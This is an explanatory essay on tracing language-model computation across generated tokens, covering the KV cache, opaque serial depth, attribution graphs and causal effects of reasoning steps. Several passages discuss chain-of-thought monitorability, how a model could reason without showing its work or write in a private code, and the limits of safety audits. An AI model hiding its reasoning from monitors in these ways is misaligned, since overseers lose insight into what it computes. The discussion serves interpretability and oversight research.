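# Explaining Language Model Behaviour Across Generated Tokens: Causal Methods Beyond the Single Forward Pass

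## How a language model computes across tokens

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a long answer involves thousands of linked computations. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have mostly examined these computations separately. An attribution graph, for example, explains the choice of one token and takes the text before it as given. Explaining a longer passage requires knowing which earlier steps caused the later ones, and by what path.

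Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so they generate long stretches of text. The full sequence of tokens a model generates, including its reasoning, is called a trace. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected twenty solutions to hard mathematics questions from a 48-layer reasoning model, which averaged 144 sentences, or 4,208 tokens. They argue that methods built around a single run of the network, called a forward pass, are too fine-grained for a model that takes its own output as input.

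### One generation step

Software first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The network then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's open Llama 3 models, which have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The smallest of these models has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the largest has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers.

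Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. For attention, the layer computes three shorter vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights. No position can attend to a later one. The Llama 3 models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, which is how attention takes word order into account. Leaving out that rotation and some normalising steps, and with a single set of queries, keys and values per layer, the computation at layer $l$ and position $t$ is

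$$q_t^{(l)} = W_Q^{(l)} h_t^{(l-1)}, \qquad k_t^{(l)} = W_K^{(l)} h_t^{(l-1)}, \qquad v_t^{(l)} = W_V^{(l)} h_t^{(l-1)}$$

$$a_t^{(l)} = W_O^{(l)} \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}^{(l)} \, v_i^{(l)}, \qquad \alpha_{t,i}^{(l)} \propto \exp\big(q_t^{(l)} \cdot k_i^{(l)}\big)$$

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + \mathrm{FF}^{(l)}\big(h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)}\big)$$

where each $W$ is a matrix of trained weights and FF is the feed-forward network.

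Since earlier positions never see later ones, their keys and values stay the same when a new token arrives. Software therefore keeps them in memory, at every layer and for every token so far, in what engineers call the KV cache. As Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedup*, explain, this cuts the cost of each new token from one that grows with the square of the text's length to one that grows in proportion to it. It also gives a compact way to write down a generation step. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, note that the current token and the cache together determine the next forward pass. Let $x_t$ be the token at position $t$, $H_t$ the hidden states at that position across all $L$ layers, and $C_t$ the cache after $t$ tokens. Then

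$$(H_t, C_t) = F(x_t, C_{t-1})$$

$$p_{t+1} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}} \, h_t^{(L)}\big)$$

$$x_{t+1} = g(p_{t+1}, u_{t+1})$$

The first line is the forward pass. The second turns the top hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The third samples the next token using $u_{t+1}$, a random number between 0 and 1. The function $g$ lays the probabilities end to end along that interval and picks the token whose stretch contains $u_{t+1}$. Users can adjust the probabilities before sampling. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a "top-p" setting of 0.95 keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Bogdan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, both common settings.

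Three steps of the process, unrolled, make this graph:

```
              u2            u3            u4
              |             |             |
              v             v             v
x1 --> H1 --> x2 --> H2 --> x3 --> H3 --> x4
       |             ^|            ^^
       +-------------+|            ||
       |              +------------+|
       +----------------------------+
```

The arrows underneath are the cache. $H_3$ depends on the token $x_3$ directly, and on everything before it through stored keys and values.

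### The sampled token and the cached states

A step can therefore influence later steps in two ways. Its forward pass produces a token, which is the input to the next pass, and stores keys and values, which every later pass can read. Once the model has processed a token such as $x_2$, later passes can access it only through the keys and values stored at its position. Layer $l$ computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so the cache never includes the top layer's output, which affects later steps only through the token drawn from it.

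The cache can carry far more information than the choice of token. A choice among 130,000 tokens carries at most $\log_2 130{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, and much less when the next word is easy to guess. For every token, each Llama 3 model stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per layer, or 2,048 numbers per layer. A 32-layer model therefore stores 65,536 numbers per token, about a million bits at the usual 16 bits each, and a 126-layer model stores about four million bits. Developers have since shrunk the cache. DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model stores 890 bytes per token for attention over the full text, 437 times less than the company's first model did. That is still about 7,000 bits, roughly 400 times the most a token choice can carry, and it excludes a separate store that covers only the most recent tokens.

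These figures are upper limits on storage. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the cache is a deterministic function of the text so far, so its entropy given the text is zero. Deleting the cache and running the network over the same text again would produce the same keys and values. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cache carries no information beyond what the model would recompute from the tokens. The million bits hold finished computation, such as a partial result or a guess about where the sentence is going, in a form that later passes can use without repeating the work.

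It follows that sampling is the only source of randomness in the process. Fix the prompt and the draws $u_2, u_3, \ldots$, and the whole trace is fixed, along with every hidden state in it. With greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token, the prompt alone settles everything. (If a model calls outside tools, their replies can vary too, but they enter as text like anything else.)

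On real hardware this is only approximately true. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers can change the last digits of the sum, and that order may depend on which other users' requests the machine is processing at the same time. When two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference can change which one is chosen, and the traces diverge from there. DeepSeek-AI's engineers wrote routines for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that make results reproducible to the last bit. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a serving system that sometimes rebuilds part of the cache approximately, by rerunning only the most recent tokens. The loss in performance is negligible, but anyone who compares hidden states between two runs of such a system should first check that identical text gives identical states.

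### Why written tokens add serial computation

The cache can hold much more than a token, but a model still gains from writing its reasoning down because sampled tokens allow longer paths of computation. When layer $l$ attends to an earlier position, it reads keys and values computed from the output of layer $l-1$ there, so every step through the cache also moves up one layer. A path that avoids the sampled tokens can therefore pass through at most the model's $L$ layers, however long the text grows. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the written text is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. A sampled token takes the output of the top layer and feeds it into the bottom of the next pass, so a path can go through all the layers again. In the 48-layer model that Bogdan and colleagues studied, the longest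 path without sampled tokens has 48 layers, while a trace of 4,208 tokens allows a path of about 200,000 layers through the sampled tokens.

Levy and colleagues compare a language model generating text to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, who every ten seconds loses all memory of what has happened there. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person can still solve long problems, because the board carries intermediate results from one interval to the next. But the board need not show all the work. The person could do several sums mentally and write only the last result, or write in a private code.

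*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems that a shallow, highly parallel circuit can solve when it answers without writing intermediate tokens. If it first writes $T$ intermediate tokens, it can carry out any computation that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can, because each token records the output of one gate and later passes look up the outputs they need. If the number of intermediate tokens grows only logarithmically with the input's length, they add almost nothing, because a parallel circuit can try every possible chain at once and keep the consistent one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also finds that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, but that a number proportional to the input's length makes transformers more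 powerful on sequential problems.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task of this sort, composing a long list of shuffles of five objects. Without intermediate steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Models that wrote out the partial compositions solved the task. A third group was trained with the partial compositions as extra labels but could not write them down and feed them back. It did not solve the task well either, so the benefit came from putting results back into the input, not from the richer training signal. The theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute, not what a trained model does. The experiment is consistent with the claim that a shallow transformer cannot solve the shuffle task without intermediate steps, but that claim rests on a standard unproved conjecture about circuits.

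*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much a model can compute between one token and the next by its opaque serial depth, the longest chain of elementary operations that passes through no readable intermediate step. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper calculates an upper bound of 11,662 operations at full text length, and doubling that length adds only 20. This bound allows for a good deal of unwritten computation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses its own, similar count and finds that no open model reasoning in ordinary text exceeds 17,000.

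Some newer designs get around the limit. Latent-reasoning models feed a hidden state back in as the next input, which adds an arrow to the graph from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next, with no token in between. Looped transformers run the same layers several times before producing each token. According to press reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is looped; Sheffield and colleagues quote the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In either design, the hidden states can still be a deterministic function of the text if the designers add no noise, but the model can do more serial computation that the text doesn't show.

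### Causal vocabulary, with one example

The three generation equations form a structural causal model, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's term for a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and, where needed, a noise term. Anyone with a language model's weights knows these equations exactly, whereas epidemiologists and economists have to guess theirs. But the equations are far too large to read, so explanations use coarser variables, such as whether a certain sentence appears.

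Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions, half of them easy and half hard. After a first calculation it sometimes writes "Wait": in 10% of traces on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. Having written "Wait", it does a second calculation 80% of the time, and otherwise it never does. On easy questions it is right 90% of the time without the second calculation and always right with it. On hard questions the figures are 40% and 60%. (The numbers are invented.)

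An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves all the other equations alone. Here, it means inserting "Wait" in every trace, or removing it from every trace, whatever the question. Inserting it gives 77% right answers and removing it gives 65%, so the word helps by 12 percentage points. Sorting the traces without intervening makes the word look harmful, because traces with "Wait" are right 62% of the time and those without it are right 75% of the time.

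Difficulty produced the false impression because it makes "Wait" more likely and right answers less likely. A variable that influences both a supposed cause and its outcome is called a confounder. If the second calculation never changed an answer, "Wait" would have no effect, but traces containing it would still be right less often, 47% of the time against 75% for traces without it. Difficulty would then be a common driver, an earlier variable that makes two later ones correlate although neither causes the other. In the original example, the second calculation is a mediator, a variable that transmits the effect of a cause to its outcome, so preventing that calculation would remove the effect of "Wait".

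Random sampling makes it possible to estimate the effects of written tokens without confounding. When many runs have exactly the same text up to some point, their difficulty and hidden states are also the same, so any difference in the next token comes from the random draw alone. Comparing these runs amounts to a randomised trial with known probabilities, though it cannot measure the effects of tokens that the top-p cutoff excludes. The cached states are not sampled separately and never vary when the text is fixed, so recorded traces cannot show what the model would have written from the same text with a different cache. To find that out, an experimenter has to overwrite the cache while leaving the text unchanged.

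## What circuit tracing explains and where it stops

Circuit tracing identifies the internal steps that led a model to one particular next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the version described here. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one experiment, the model internally represented a possible rhyming word for the end of a line before it began writing that line.

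### Building an attribution graph

The feed-forward network in each layer consists of units called neurons. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons is hard to read. Circuit tracing therefore starts by training a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward networks using different units, called features. The transcoder has far more features than the original networks have neurons, but only a few are active at any one token. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

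Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and every later one. At a given token position, let $r^{(l)}$ be the vector that enters the feed-forward network of layer $l$, and $y^{(l)}$ that network's output. The feature activations $z^{(l)}$ and the transcoder's imitation $\hat{y}^{(l)}$ are

$$z^{(l)} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)} r^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(l' \to l)} z^{(l')}$$

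where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training shrinks the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and $y$ and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

Replacing $y$ with $\hat{y}$ at every layer gives a rough copy of the original model, called a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token in half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. Researchers therefore correct the copy for the prompt they are studying. They add the reconstruction errors back in as constants and freeze the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected copy behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt,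 as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

With those parts frozen, everything that connects one feature to the next is linear, so each feature has a well-defined direct effect on every later one. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the change in the target's input per unit of the source's activation, counting only routes that pass through no other feature. A target's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold. Edges can also start from the input tokens and from the reconstruction errors, and they can end at a candidate for the next token.

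Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which ones matter, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values, rescale them so that the edges entering each node sum to one, and put them in a matrix $\bar{A}$. Its square gives the strength of two-step paths, its cube that of three-step paths, and so on, so the total over paths of every length is

$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

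The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which cuts their number roughly tenfold.

A person then looks at the texts that activate each remaining feature most strongly, labels the feature and groups similar features together. *ADAG* (2026) instead gives the descriptions to a language model. Either way, labels can mislead. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), two features that both appeared to represent "green" were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other, which turned out to represent the numerical codes that programmers use for colours, had no effect.

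Since the graph describes the replacement model, the last step is to change features in the original model and check whether the predicted effects occur. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and its graph has a group of Texas features in the middle. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". In a more systematic test, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first. The predictions are reasonably accurate one layer after a change but much less accurate over many layers.

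### The rhyming couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

An important part of the graph traced back from "rabbit" was on the newline token between the poem's two lines. Features on the word "it" activated features for its rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". All this happened before the model wrote any of the second line. The candidate features then had positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme.

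Suppressing these features at the newline, or injecting features for other words and rhymes, strongly changed the probabilities for the final word. The researchers then tested one position at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a "green" feature from another poem. The intervention worked only at the newline. The words of the line stayed the same in these tests, so the effect must have reached the last position through stored keys and values.

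The plan also affected the words in between. A second graph, for the word "like", contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model choose a different word there, one that suited an ending in "habit". The couplet therefore provides evidence of both forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, and backward planning, in which the representation also causes the model to write text that leads up to it.

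In another set of tests, the researchers intervened at the newline and let the model write the whole line again, estimating the probabilities of the final words from 500 samples per experiment. The model restructured its line to arrive at the new word. They then injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about boxes of books, for example, the "green" feature led to "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". (The count may be a little generous, since one of the successes on display for "rabbit" ends in "hare".)

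The 70% measures how well a planted word can steer a line, not how often the model plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the transcoder had no feature for the planned word or the model had not planned, and the graphs don't show which.

### Written words as fixed inputs

An attribution graph explains one token, but it also covers earlier positions, because the frozen attention weights carry effects between positions. The couplet's graph, for example, goes back to the newline and to "it" in the line before. In this respect, attribution graphs are more detailed than many automatic methods for finding circuits, which treat a component as equally relevant everywhere in the text. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found that adding up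 a connection's effects over positions can hide large effects of opposite sign, because they cancel out. In a test on GPT-2, circuits that kept positions apart were about as faithful to the model as circuits that did not, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

The graph for "rabbit" does not explain the text between the newline and the rhyme. Each word of "His hunger was like a starving" is an input to the graph, with edges leading out and none leading in. "Starving" probably made "rabbit" more likely, and the graph can show by how much. But the model wrote "starving" itself, perhaps because it had already planned to end the line with "rabbit", and the graph has no path from the newline through that word choice to the rhyme. It can therefore understate how much the plan mattered.

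The graph for "rabbit" also doesn't show whether other words would have led to the same ending. The model might have reached "rabbit" however it began the line, or only if it made a comparison. Lindsey and colleagues learned how the rest of the line responds to the plan by intervening on the plan and sampling the line again. The separate graph for "like" explains one of the words leading to "rabbit", but it also takes the words before it, "His hunger was", as given.

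### Joining graphs across sampled tokens

To explain a trace of $T$ tokens, one could make a graph for each token and connect the $T$ graphs. Each graph ends with the probabilities for a token, and the next graph has the chosen token among its inputs. Neither graph includes the sampling step between them, $x_{t+1} = g(p_{t+1}, u_{t+1})$.

Direct effects cannot capture influence that passes through a sampled token. An edge weight depends on a derivative, which measures how much the target changes for a tiny change in the source. With the random draw $u$ fixed, a tiny change in the probabilities almost never changes which token is sampled, so the derivative is zero. At the exact point where the token switches, the derivative is undefined. Multiplying edge weights along a path that includes a sampled token therefore gives a product that is either zero or undefined.

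Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "His hunger was" the model writes "like" 60% of the time and "a" 40% of the time, and that the line ends in "rabbit" 90% of the time after "like" and 30% after "a". The overall chance of "rabbit" is 66%. An intervention at the newline then lowers the probability of "like" to 50%. In nine draws out of ten, the model writes the same word as before, so nothing changes by this route. In the tenth, "like" becomes "a", and the chance of "rabbit" drops by 60 percentage points. On average, the intervention lowers the chance of "rabbit" by 6 points, but no single recorded run contains an effect of that size.

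Averaging over draws does make the effect smooth. Let $z$ be the activation of a feature at the newline, $p_v(z)$ the probability that the next word is $v$, and $R_v(z)$ the chance that the line ends in "rabbit" once the model has written $v$. Then the chance of "rabbit" is $R = \sum_v p_v R_v$, and

$$\frac{dR}{dz} = \sum_v \frac{dp_v}{dz} \, R_v + \sum_v p_v \, \frac{dR_v}{dz}$$

The first sum is the effect through the choice of the next word. A graph for that word can supply $dp_v/dz$, at least approximately, but not $R_v$ for words the model did not write, such as the 30% in the example, because $R_v$ depends on text that does not exist yet. The second sum is the effect that remains when the next word is held fixed, and it splits in the same way at each following word.

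The recorded graphs can't be used to find the missing terms. If "a" replaces "like", later passes have different attention weights, active features and reconstruction errors, so the graphs recorded after that point no longer apply. Learning $R_v$ requires letting the model continue from $v$ or estimating what it would do.

Several papers go beyond a graph for one token. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) makes a separate graph for each reasoning step and uses it to classify the step as correct or incorrect. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. *GraphGhost* (2025) collects the dependencies between tokens along a chain of reasoning, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025)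 passes influence scores from token to token through the generated text. Such scores can describe how the written words depended on one another, but not what would have followed if the model had written different words.

### Attention, errors and the success rate

Circuit tracing is also limited within a single forward pass. It freezes the attention weights, so its graphs show what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model attended to the position it came from. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku writes "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not to "sad". Ameisen and colleagues say this omission makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

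Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, responded in July 2025 with a way to trace attention itself. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, each a linear function of one hidden state. If the two hidden states are sums of features with activations $z_i$ and $z_j$ and directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

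$$q \cdot k \approx \sum_{i,j} z_i \, z_j \; d_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K \, d_j$$

Bias and error terms also contribute to the attention score, as does the rotation for word order in models that use it. For each edge in the graph, the method also records how much of the effect went through each attention head, one of the parallel sets of queries, keys and values within a layer. In the "Aunt Sally" case, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of those heads, the model produced typical aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally".

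To explain attention, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which break down the hidden state itself instead of the feed-forward network's output. As a result, effects through the feed-forward networks are no longer linear. Positions also compete for attention, and the method does not automatically identify the features that kept attention away from other positions. Still, it fills the largest gap in the original graphs. In spring 2026, Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make attribution graphs, announced circuit tracing with attention. The method does not solve the sampling problem, because it explains attention over existing text.

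Reconstruction errors are harder to overcome. They enter the graph as nodes with no inputs and no interpretation, so tracing stops at them. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so they could not find out what triggered the model's refusal. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, writing a review with researchers from five organisations, also report that errors often block the tracing of important circuits.

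Better transcoders help somewhat. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary from layer to layer. Compared with a version that fixes the number per layer, this raises the share of influence that passes only through features by 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that reconstructing each layer's output well does not ensure that the model's predictions are preserved. Its transcoders reconstructed layer outputs about as accurately as sparse sets of the model's own neurons did, yet the model's predictions changed more when it ran on the transcoders.

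Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and the selection does not weaken that claim. But it matters when someone uses the method to check for hidden planning, because a graph without a plan in it is weak evidence that the model had none. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that a safety audit that finds nothing would justify only a very modest change in belief.

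### Cost and long contexts

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters takes about 3,800 hours on one H100 data-centre chip. Each graph then requires further computation. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free library that handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. They note that the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the input. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses the library, skips any prompt longer than 550 characters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on one H100.

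At that rate, making one graph for each of the 4,208 tokens in the average trace that Bogdan and colleagues collected would take 58 days. It would take longer without a limit on graph size, because at Haiku's 235 active features per token, the last graph would start with about a million features. Simpler attention would reduce the time. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 so that most attention connections had no effect, which cut the time per graph from several hours to several minutes.

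Another approach is to use fewer nodes. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the hidden states over each turn of a conversation and built graphs from features of the averages. With four layers, a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens gives about 5,000 candidate nodes instead of 128,000. They applied this method to a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally repeated itself meaninglessly. The graph linked the repetition to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and linked that feature to earlier turns about nuclear weapons and AI safety. A graph built from ordinary token features linked the repetition to chemical names and a data format.

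Der and colleagues tested the edges by altering source features in 300 other conversations of two, four and six turns. The targets almost always moved in the predicted direction. The predicted effect sizes were less accurate in longer conversations, and less accurate for turn averages than for token features, although these are the cases where the graphs save the most work.

These graphs also take sampled text as given. The graph of the 14-turn conversation traces the final breakdown to earlier turns, but it does not explain the model's own earlier replies, including the first one in which it complied. Averaging loses the order of events within a turn. Such a graph would average the "rabbit" plan at the newline together with the line that the model wrote to reach it.

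## Stating the causal question about a sequence of steps

Finding out what a model would have done if one of its written steps had been different requires an experiment. The experimenter must first decide what to change and what is allowed to change in response. Suppose a model writes a plan, then a calculation, then an answer. Changing the plan may have no effect on the answer if the calculation is held fixed, but a large effect if the model can write a new calculation.

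### Three effects of one step

Cut a trace just before the step of interest. Let $s$ be the step that the model wrote there and $s'$ an alternative, such as a different sentence or no sentence at all. Let $M(s)$ be the text that the model goes on to write after $s$, up to the answer, and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. $Y(s)$ is the outcome when the experimenter supplies $s$ and the model writes everything after it. $Y(s,m)$ is the outcome when the experimenter also supplies the later text $m$, so that the model writes only the answer. Averaging over the random draws, with the text before the step unchanged, gives three effects:

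$$\text{total effect} = E[Y(s)] - E[Y(s')]$$

$$\text{controlled direct effect at } m = E[Y(s,m)] - E[Y(s',m)]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = E[Y(s,M(s))] - E[Y(s,M(s'))]$$

To measure the total effect, the experimenter lets everything after the step respond. To measure the controlled direct effect, the experimenter fixes the later text at some $m$, and the result can depend on $m$. The indirect effect is the part that goes through a mediator, here the later text. To measure it, the experimenter keeps $s$ but follows it with text that the model wrote after $s'$. Subtracting the indirect effect from the total effect leaves what statisticians call the pure or natural direct effect. The mediator can also be a single later sentence, or something unwritten, such as the cached states.

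Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace these definitions to Robins, a physician and a founder of modern causal inference. They point out that a controlled direct effect makes sense only if someone can say what it would mean to set the mediator. This is often hard in medicine, but with a language model the experimenter can set the mediator by typing in the text.

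Published experiments on reasoning models differ in which effect they measure. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, studied DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long "thinking" passage, then a shorter explanation, then an answer. They replaced one of these parts with random reasoning while freezing the others. On a set of competition mathematics problems, random thinking lowered accuracy only from 96.2% to 95.6%, while a random explanation lowered it to 85.8%. By their test, thinking does not cause the answer on these problems. But the test measures a controlled direct effect, because it leaves the original explanation in place. The model wrote that explanation after its real thinking, so the total effect of the thinking could still be very large.

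*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds small random offsets to the numbers in a step and then makes the model answer immediately, with the earlier steps either intact or altered in the same way. Because the model writes no further steps, a step that only prepares for later work could count as "decorative". *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) generates new steps after its interventions, so the interventions can affect later steps.

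### A check that appears to do harm

Suppose a model computes an intermediate result $L$, which is right half the time. It then may or may not write a check $A$, and finally it answers. It writes the check with probability 0.8 if $L$ is wrong and 0.2 if $L$ is right. When $L$ is right, the answer is right 90% of the time, with or without a check. When $L$ is wrong, the answer is right 50% of the time with a check and 30% without. (The numbers are invented.) A thousand traces would look like this on average:

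| | With a check | Without a check |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ right | 100 traces, 90% succeed | 400 traces, 90% succeed |
| $L$ wrong | 400 traces, 50% succeed | 100 traces, 30% succeed |
| All | 500 traces, 58% succeed | 500 traces, 78% succeed |

The check appears to lower the success rate by 20 percentage points because $L$ is a confounder, like difficulty in the "Wait" example. Forcing a check in every trace would leave $L$ right half the time, so the success rate would be $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 70\%$. Removing the check from every trace would give $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 60\%$, so the check raises the success rate by 10 percentage points.

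The effect of forcing checks also depends on the comparison. The model normally succeeds 68% of the time. Making it check everywhere raises this by only two points, while forbidding checks lowers it by eight. A rule of checking only wrong results would also reach 70%, with half as many checks. Robins's framework includes these rules, which are called dynamic regimes. An example from medicine is stopping a drug when it becomes toxic.

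### When earlier steps change the conditions for later ones

In this example, comparing only traces with the same $L$ gives the right answer. The check adds 20 points when $L$ is wrong and nothing when $L$ is right, or 10 on average. This kind of adjustment fails once the question is about several steps. Robins encountered this problem in medicine, where doctors may treat an HIV patient, measure the patient's immune cells, and then decide on further treatment. The analyst needs to adjust for the cell count because it influences the second decision and predicts survival, but the first treatment also changed it.

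We can see this in a trace by adding an earlier step $S$ to the checking example. In half of the traces, chosen at random, the model first writes out the quantities in the problem. $L$ is right 70% of the time with this setup and 30% without it, so it is still right half the time overall. The setup affects the check and the answer only through $L$.

A simple comparison makes the setup and the check together look slightly harmful, because traces with both succeed 64.7% of the time and traces with neither succeed 67.9% of the time. Adjusting for $L$ removes the bias in the estimated effect of the check, but it also removes the whole effect of the setup. Among traces where $L$ is right, 90% succeed with or without the setup, because the setup improves success only by making $L$ right.

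Adjusting for $L$ can also create a false effect. Suppose some questions are easier than others, and the analyst has not recorded which. A trace with a correct $L$ but no setup probably had an easy question, and easy questions more often end in correct answers. Among traces with a correct $L$, those with the setup would therefore tend to have harder questions, which would make the setup look harmful. *Treatment Effect Learning Under Sequential Randomization* (Friedberg, Mudd and colleagues, 2025) describes both problems in online experiments at Meta, where a user's response to one treatment can influence what happens in the next session.

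Robins's solution is the g-formula. For the two steps here it is

$$E[Y(s,a)] = \sum_l P(L=l \mid S=s)\; E[Y \mid S=s, L=l, A=a]$$

The formula keeps $L$'s usual dependence on the setup but omits the probability of the check, because the experimenter now decides whether the check happens. With both steps, the success rate is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 78\%$, and with neither it is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 48\%$. Together, the two steps raise the success rate by 30 percentage points, although the raw comparison showed a loss of 3.

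For a trace with $K$ decisions $a_1, \ldots, a_K$, let $l_k$ be the text that comes just before decision $k$. Then

$$E[Y(a_1,\ldots,a_K)] = \sum_{l_1,\ldots,l_K} E[Y \mid a_{1:K}, l_{1:K}] \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(l_k \mid a_{1:k-1}, l_{1:k-1})$$

where $a_{1:k}$ means the first $k$ decisions.

In the same example, the effects defined earlier take four different values, all of them correct measures of how much the setup mattered. When the model is free to check or not, the setup raises success from 59.2% to 76.8%, a total effect of 17.6 points. The setup's controlled direct effect is 16 points with a check forced in every trace. It is 24 points with checks forbidden, because the model then has no later chance to catch a mistake. With $L$ held fixed as well, the effect is zero.

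The indirect effect of the setup through the check has no single value. Computing it requires knowing, for a run where $L$ came out wrong after the setup, whether $L$ would have been right without the setup, since that determines how likely a check would have been. The indirect effect is zero if the setup never makes $L$ wrong when it would otherwise have been right, and 3.6 points if it does so as often as the probabilities allow. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that this difficulty arises whenever some variable lies both on a path from the first action to the mediator and on another path to the outcome. Such variables will be common in long traces.

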